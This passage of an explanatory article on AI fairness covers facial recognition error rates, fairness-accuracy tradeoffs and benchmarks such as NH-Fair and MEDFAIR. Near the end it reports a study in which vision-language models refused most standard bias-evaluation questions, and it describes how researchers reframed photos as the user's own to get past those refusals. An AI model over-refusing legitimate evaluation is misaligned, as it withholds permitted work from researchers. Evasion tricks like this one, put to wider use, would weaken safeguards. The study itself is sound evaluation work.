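The National Physical Laboratory also tested a replacement algorithm from Idemia on the same volunteers. In the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the highest score for a false match was 3,051 and the lowest for a true match was 3,981. Any threshold between these scores gave no errors for any group, which is the perfect prediction that Kleinberg and colleagues allow as an exception.

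The gaps reappeared outside this range. At a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm missed 7.5% of matches for Black people, 4.8% for White people and 2.6% for Asian people. At a low threshold that produced false matches in 2% of searches overall, the false match rates were 2.4% for Black people and 1.5% for White people, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Cognitec algorithm had false match rates of 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for White people when its overall rate was 2.7%. The size of the gap therefore depends on both the threshold and the algorithm.

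The perfect result may not hold in police work. The national database has about 100 times as many photographs as the test, so it contains more lookalikes, and many of the images that police submit are worse than those in the test. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the Cognitec software dates from 2020 and has had several updates since. The test therefore did not compare the two companies' latest products.

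Officers are supposed to check every match and look for other evidence. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know this, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The same month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog.

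British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026. One of the people arrested was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not.

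### When group membership is relevant

Treating everyone identically can cause errors. Doctors usually diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin is below 13 grams per decilitre in men and below 12 in women who are not pregnant. A model that applied the male limit to everyone would classify a healthy woman with a level of 12.5 as anaemic.

The same test result can also mean different things for women and men. Suppose a test detects 80% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people in both sexes. If 20% of one sex and 2% of the other have the disease, a positive result means an 80% chance of illness in the higher-risk sex and about 25% in the other. The test satisfies equalized odds, but a doctor who ignored the patient's sex would misjudge the risk. Sex is a legitimate input here rather than a shortcut, because its link with the disease also holds for new patients.

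Leaving out sex can reverse the pattern a model learns. In an example from Barr and colleagues, women have lower average incomes than men and reoffend less. A model that ignores sex might therefore predict more reoffending at higher incomes, even if higher income goes with less reoffending among both women and men. Chouldechova also cites early findings that PCRA was calibrated by race but not by gender, so the same score meant a different risk for women and men.

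### Language models that ignore differences

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can tell when group differences matter. For example, the US military draft has historically applied to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks the paper reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring group membership.

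Their own suite contains eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four concern facts, such as when American law allows an employer to consider religion. The other four concern values, such as who should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party. In each benchmark, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups in 1,000 questions and treats them the same in the other 1,000.

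For the questions that call for a distinction, let $A$ be the number of times the model picks the right group, $B$ the wrong group and $C$ neither. For the other questions, let $D$ and $E$ be the number of times it wrongly picks one group or the other. The two scores are

$$\mathrm{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \mathrm{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

If a model picks the right group 600 times out of 1,000 and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the other questions, its scores are 0.6 and 0.75. Random guessing gives a score of one third on both measures. CtxtAware leaves out $B$, so picking the wrong group when a distinction is needed does not lower that score.

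Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Prompts that told models to be unbiased lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

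The answers to the value questions are disputable. One question asks whether more should be done to increase the number of Black management analysts, and people who oppose affirmative action will reject the answer marked correct. The researchers accept this and recommend that users choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose. The suite also leaves out medical differences, and much of it is specific to the United States.

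A later study, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models may recognise the differences but fail to use them. In its two-step method, models first decide whether group membership is relevant and only then answer. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, and the four value benchmarks, this method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 comparisons with other prompts. A higher DiffAware score alone does not show better judgement, because a model can raise it by distinguishing between groups more often, including when it shouldn't. Giving models the correct answer to the first step also did not always improve their final answer.

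### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A fairness requirement rules out some models, so the best model that meets it cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. Corbett-Davies and others argue that meeting common fairness definitions in criminal justice therefore means sacrificing some public safety. If two groups have different base rates, equalising their false positive rates usually requires a different risk threshold for each. A court would then release some people while detaining others who pose a lower risk.

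Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object to how researchers measure the accuracy lost by making a model fairer. COMPAS data record arrests, not crimes, so accuracy on them partly measures how well a model reproduces police behaviour. Analysing the data, they also found that models such as COMPAS add to the racial bias already in the records.

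An invented example shows how the measured loss of accuracy can mislead. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and half of each group shows warning signs. In both groups, 80% of the people with warning signs offend, compared with 10% of the others. Police arrest every offender in group A but only half of those in group B. The most accurate predictor of arrest flags people with warning signs only in group A, because fewer than half of the people with warning signs in group B get arrested. A model that has to flag both groups at the same rate predicts arrests most accurately by flagging everyone with warning signs.

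| Model | Accuracy in predicting arrests | Accuracy in predicting offences |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 81% | 70% |
| Demographic parity | 76% | 85% |

Demographic parity seems to lose 5 points but actually gains 15. If police had arrested every offender and group B had offended half as often, the 5-point loss would be real. The arrest records would look the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether the loss is real.

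Error rates based on the same records can mislead too. When errors are measured against arrests, the model with demographic parity has a false positive rate of 18% in group A and 39% in group B. It would look biased against group B, even though it gives the same treatment to people who behave alike.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust the measured loss from fairness requirements, but it also makes it hard to show that the true loss is zero. Fairness requirements do cause a loss, as Corbett-Davies and others argue, when the labels are accurate, the groups really differ and the model is already close to the best possible. But when the labels themselves favour one group, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that the loss can be much smaller, or that fairness can even bring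 a gain.

A model that still has room to improve may also become fairer without losing accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and others showing that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, so an institution may be able to choose one with a smaller gap between groups. NIST (2019) tested algorithms that search a database of faces and found that the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

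## Which remedies hold up against a well-tuned ordinary model?

A fairness method can look better than it is if researchers compare it with a barely tuned ordinary model. Standard training has many settings, and choosing them well can raise accuracy for every group. To measure what the fairness method itself contributes, researchers have to tune the ordinary model as thoroughly as the fairness method.

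### Four remedies and the sources they assume

A fairness penalty adds a measure of the gap to the loss:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\,\big|\bar{f}_A(\theta) - \bar{f}_B(\theta)\big|$$

Here $\bar{f}_A$ and $\bar{f}_B$ are the average scores of groups A and B, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the gap. This version pushes the model towards demographic parity. Comparing only people with the same label pushes it towards equalized odds. Using a penalty assumes that the bias comes from the objective and that some model with a smaller gap is nearly as accurate. If no such model exists, the penalty can narrow the gap only by causing more errors.

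Adversarial removal trains a second network, the adversary, to guess a person's group from the first network's internal features. The first network learns features that minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,L_{\text{adversary}}$$

so it gains when the adversary guesses badly. The method assumes that group membership serves as a shortcut. Where membership is relevant, as sex is in diagnosing anaemia, the method removes useful information.

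Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. It gives each group $g$ a weight, multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$ at each step, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 0.6, a step with $\eta = 1$ changes the weights to about 40% and 60%. The method assumes that training leaves a group's loss higher than necessary. If the loss is high because of noise, group DRO keeps adding weight to errors that no model can avoid.

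Group-specific thresholds change the decisions without changing the trained model. Suppose 80% of ill people in group A score above 0.5, but only 60% of ill people in group B do. If 80% of ill people in group B score above 0.4, lowering that group's threshold to 0.4 equalises the true positive rates, but probably also refers more healthy people in group B. This remedy assumes that the scores are informative and that the disparity comes from using a single cut-off. It also requires knowing or guessing each person's group.

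All four still train the model on the recorded label, so none of them replaces a bad proxy such as health costs.

### How NH-Fair makes the comparison

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, published in February 2026, introduces a benchmark called NH-Fair. It uses seven image datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 200,000 | Wavy hair or not | Women, men |
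| UTKFace | 23,000 | Woman or man | White, other |
| FairFace | 100,000 | Seven race categories | Women, men |
| Facet | 30,000 | Face visible or not | Women, men |
| HAM10000 | 10,000 | Malignant or benign | Younger, older |
| Fitz17k | 17,000 | Malignant or benign | Lighter, darker skin |
| Waterbirds | 11,000 | Water bird or land bird | Water, land background |

The team compared standard training with 13 methods. Two alter the images. RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations, and Mixup blends pairs of pictures. Three choose or resample the training examples (resampling, bias mimicking and FIS). The other eight are two penalties (GapReg and MCDP), adversarial removal (LAFTR), group DRO, separate classifiers, last-layer retraining, the post-processing tool OxonFair, and FSCL. FSCL trains a network to produce similar features for people with the same label, regardless of their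 group.

Every method used the same small pretrained network, ResNet-18. The team tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and averaged the final results over five runs. The work took more than 10,000 hours on graphics processors.

The team first chose a baseline, the ordinary model whose accuracies came closest to the best achieved for each group. For example, three settings of standard training might give the two groups accuracies of 90% and 80%, 88% and 84%, and 86% and 85%. The best result for each group is 90% and 85%, which no single model achieves. The second model comes closest, at a distance of $\sqrt{2^2+1^2} \approx 2.2$ points, so it becomes the baseline.

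The team then chose a model for each remedy with a "fairness without harm" rule. If any models beat the baseline for both groups, the rule selects the one with the smallest gap. If none do, it selects the model with the smallest gap among those that help the worse-off group but harm the other. If every candidate is worse for both groups, it selects the one closest to the baseline. It excludes models that help the better-off group and harm the worse-off one. The team applied the rule to validation images and then evaluated the chosen models on test images.

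### Most remedies harm at least one group

These are the numbers of datasets on which each method's chosen model had each outcome on the test images:

| Method | Both groups gain | Only the worse-off group gains | Both groups lose | Only the better-off group gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bias mimicking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
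| LAFTR (adversarial) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| MCDP (penalty) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Separate classifiers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| OxonFair (six datasets) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GapReg (penalty) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| FIS | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The counts do not distinguish small losses from large ones, but the team's statistical tests led to a similar conclusion that most fairness methods do not reliably outperform well-tuned standard training when accuracy is also considered. A single check can be misleading, since last-layer retraining helped both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two test sets.

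The comparison slightly favors the remedies. The rule searches each remedy's models for one that beats the baseline on the validation images, and some will do so by luck. Repeating the search for standard training under the same rule would have shown how often that happens.

The penalties reduced the disparities they were designed to reduce. On CelebA, MCDP cut the gap between women and men in the rate of positive predictions from 33 percentage points to 7, but overall accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.3% and the worse-off group's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.1%. On HAM10000, it scored more than 99 out of 100 for both demographic parity and equalized odds, but AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Those fairness scores may mean little, because 86% of the lesions in that dataset are benign and a model that called every lesion benign would score 100 on both.

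The adversarial removal method LAFTR was unpredictable. It helped both groups on three datasets, but on three others it hurt the worse-off group and widened the gap. It had the highest accuracy of any method on Facet, at 70.7%, but that accuracy varied by 7.5 points between runs. It also took about 45% more computing time than standard training.

Many methods did well on Waterbirds but poorly on pictures of people. Last-layer retraining, for example, raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 89.8%. The NH-Fair team warns that the dataset may make fairness problems look easier than they are, since its main difficulty is one known shortcut that its creators added deliberately.

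NH-Fair's Waterbirds results also look different from the worst-group figures in other studies because it groups the pictures only by background. A network that relies on the background misclassifies land birds on water and water birds on land, and these errors partly cancel when each background counts as one group. Standard training had a gap of only 2.9 points between backgrounds, but scored just 66.5 out of 100 for equalized odds.

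### Does augmentation make models fairer?

According to the paper's abstract, augmentation "consistently delivers parity gains without sacrificing utility". The accuracy results support the claim about utility better than the claim about parity. In this table, the better-off group's figure is the other group's figure plus the gap. Figures for the two skin datasets are AUC multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Worse-off group: standard | RandAugment | Better-off group: standard | RandAugment | Gap: standard | RandAugment |
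|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.76 | 83.89 | 90.52 | 90.69 | 6.76 | 6.80 |
| UTKFace | 91.78 | 92.19 | 94.04 | 94.53 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| FairFace | 66.34 | 67.69 | 67.21 | 69.13 | 0.87 | 1.44 |
| Facet | 64.25 | 64.94 | 68.56 | 68.72 | 4.31 | 3.78 |
| HAM10000 | 84.67 | 84.67 | 88.78 | 89.66 | 4.11 | 4.99 |
| Fitz17k | 88.39 | 90.15 | 91.31 | 92.66 | 2.92 | 2.51 |
| Waterbirds | 84.20 | 84.52 | 87.07 | 87.66 | 2.87 | 3.14 |

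RandAugment raised the better-off group's result on all seven datasets and the worse-off group's on six, with a tie on HAM10000. But the gap between the groups grew on five. The selection rule still counts these as successes, because a model that helps both groups qualifies however much the gap grows. The rule compares gaps only among qualifying models, not with the baseline's gap.

The changes in the gap are small compared with the variation between runs. The increase on FairFace is about one standard deviation, and the others are smaller, so RandAugment probably had little effect on the gap. The abstract's claim has somewhat more support from demographic parity, which improved on five datasets, and equalized odds, which improved on four, but most of these differences are also small.

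RandAugment is still attractive in practice because it needs no group labels and adds almost no computing time. The team left out colour changes because skin type was one of the group attributes. Combining RandAugment with MCDP or group DRO improved accuracy and narrowed the gap on UTKFace, but did not beat standard training on HAM10000.

### The choice of optimiser can matter as much as the remedy

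NH-Fair varied the settings of standard training one at a time and found that the optimiser mattered more than batch size or network size in 23 of 35 comparisons.

This finding complicates the main comparison, which searched only two optimisers, SGD and Adam, and kept the batch size at 256. On Fitz17k, standard training with AdamW reached a worst-group AUC of 0.905, level with the best of the 13 remedies and slightly above RandAugment. On Waterbirds, standard training with Adagrad reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.1% and a gap of 1.4 points, better than RandAugment on both measures. The "well-tuned" baseline could therefore have been tuned further, and some of the remedies' apparent benefits might disappear against a better one. The remedies might also improve with these optimisers, but the benchmark did not test that.

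Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet generally raised accuracy, especially on the small Fitz17k and Waterbirds datasets. It also tended to help the worse-off group, but did not consistently narrow the gap between groups.

Changing the rule for choosing among ordinary models cut the gap on HAM10000 from 5.3 points to 4.1, with no loss of overall performance. The new rule used distance to the best result for each group instead of overall AUC.

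### MEDFAIR reached a similar verdict in medicine

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared standard training with ten other methods on ten medical datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. They trained more than 7,000 models. No method was significantly better than standard training on worst-group AUC, the gap in AUC between groups or overall AUC.

The same held in tests on data from a different hospital or scanning protocol. Some methods that ranked above standard training on data like their training data ranked below it on the new data, so a remedy that closes a gap in one hospital may not close it in another.

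Choosing models by their worst-group AUC did help. Zong and colleagues considered only the ordinary models where no group could gain without another losing, and picked the one with the best worst-group AUC. The worst-off group did significantly better than when they picked by overall performance, and overall AUC did not fall significantly.

They suggest that remedies fail because each targets one source of bias, while real datasets have several. For example, resampling corrects group sizes but not wrong labels. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many points in training and assumes nothing about the source of bias, ranked highest for worst-group and overall AUC, but it too was not significantly better than standard training. With only ten datasets and many methods to compare, the tests could easily have missed a modest benefit.

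Neither SWAD nor RandAugment uses group labels. Both tend to improve results for everyone, but they can also widen the gap between groups. Whether that counts as fairer depends on the task. Zong and colleagues would prioritize the worst-off group's performance in diagnosis, where a better result for one patient doesn't harm another. The gap matters more when hospitals ration intensive care beds, because a gain for one group can mean a loss for another.

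### Are large vision-language models fairer?

NH-Fair also tested 12 vision-language models, with between 4 billion and 109 billion parameters, on the five datasets that do not concern skin disease. The models answered questions such as whether the person in a photograph had wavy hair, without any training on the task. These are the average accuracy gaps, in percentage points:

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
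|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.9 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 10.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 and 4 | 10.1 | 11.1 | 5.1 |

The averages show that larger models were usually more accurate but did not reliably have smaller gaps. The paper goes further, concluding that changing model family affected fairness much more than changing size, and advises engineers to compare families before paying for a larger model. But Gemma's gap fell by 8 points between its smallest and middle models, while the gaps of the four families' largest models differed by only about 4 points.

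The wording of the question could matter more than either. Rephrasing the question about wavy hair raised the mid-sized Gemma model's gap on CelebA from 1.8 points to 23.6. The large models also didn't always beat the small network trained for each task. They did better on UTKFace, but on CelebA the best of them reached 83.7%, compared with 86.6% for the small network with standard training.

Newer models have replaced all of these. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (April 2026) compares a Gemini model with open models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families. The open models estimated age to within five years for only 8% to 32% of people over 70. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 40% to 66% across the age groups.

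For skin tone, the scoring exaggerates the differences between groups. The test uses six skin types and counts an answer as correct if it is within one step of the true type. On people with type 5 skin, the three open models were right 0%, 5% and 37% of the time, and Gemini was right 96% of the time. The two lowest-scoring models answered "type 3" for more than 90% of these people. That answer counts as correct for people with type 4 skin, and one of the two models scored 100% on them. Both models were mostly guessing a middle value for everyone, which counts as wrong only near the ends of the scale.

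In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in August, including GPT-5, and found that many models now refuse to answer the usual questions about people in photographs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100% of a sample from four older benchmarks. The researchers instead presented a face as the user's own photograph and asked for something unrelated, such as a story or the answer to an exam question. None of the models they checked for refusals declined these requests.

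On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 had the lowest bias in exam accuracy, at 0.5 for gender and 0.4 for race, while the highest scores were 3.4 and 3.0. Random variation alone can produce a score above zero, so GPT-5's results may not reflect any real gap. Bias scores were much higher for the stories, at 14.5 for gender for GPT-5 and 48.0 for one open model, because the characters' jobs and other traits varied with the sex of the supposed user. Hirota and colleagues found that, as in NH-Fair, larger models were less biased in some model families and more biased in others. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 too.

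### Searching among equally accurate models

A firm can retrain the same model many times, without changing the training method, and keep the version with the smallest gap. In the United States, a firm may face liability if it refuses a less discriminatory policy that would serve its business equally well. Some legal scholars argue that firms must therefore search for "less discriminatory algorithms". Critics reply that this search could go on forever, because the next model might always be better.

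Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a rule for when to stop. The firm decides how large an expected reduction in the gap would justify the cost of training one more model. Suppose it has trained $t$ models, at least two, and the smallest gap so far is $u$. The rule limits the expected gain from another model to

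$$u \times \left[1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}\right]$$

The bracketed term is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the best one so far. Even a perfect model cannot reduce the gap by more than $u$, so multiplying the bracketed term by $u$ gives an upper limit on the expected gain. The firm stops when this limit falls below its chosen value. At that point, another model is not worth its cost, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

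For example, suppose the firm has trained 101 models, the smallest gap is 10 points and $\delta$ is 5%. The bracket is 7.3%, so the expected gain is at most 0.73 points. The 7.3% is well above the roughly 1% chance that the last of 102 random draws is the lowest, because the limit must hold whenever the firm decides to stop.

The smallest measured gap is probably partly due to luck, so the guarantee rests on the rough assumption that luck's contribution does not shrink as the search continues.

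Hays and colleagues tried the rule on income, employment and mortgage data, with logistic regression and two kinds of tree model. They measured how much the rate of positive predictions differed between groups. Among models trained in the same way, this difference often varied by about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, the expected improvement from training another was only hundredths of a percent. The rule generally trained tens of models more than necessary, and performed worse on the mortgage data and for logistic regression.

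The spread may be smaller in practice, because each experiment used only 3,000 records and the researchers expect larger datasets to produce more similar models. They also did not test deep networks. The random seed can change the gap a great deal in those networks, but each attempt costs far more than the $0.00004 the researchers estimate for their own models. This kind of search can find the fairest model that a training method is likely to produce, but it cannot supply information missing from the inputs or correct a bad target.

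### Trial and error instead of prediction

Both the benchmarks and the search try many models and measure the results. *Position*, the June 2026 paper that criticises this habit, gives the example of an image generator meant to show women in each profession as often as women actually work in it. Using the same proportions in the training pictures is not enough, and engineers have no known method for calculating which proportions would work. When DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men as chief executives, OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures but not the model.

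The paper contrasts this with scaling laws, which let laboratories forecast a language model's average loss from its size and computing budget before training. Group learning curves and causal graphs allow some forecasts about groups, but engineers who work with photographs or web text seldom have stable curves or know the causal graph. The NH-Fair team had to try more than 100 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and a remedy that worked on one dataset often failed on another.
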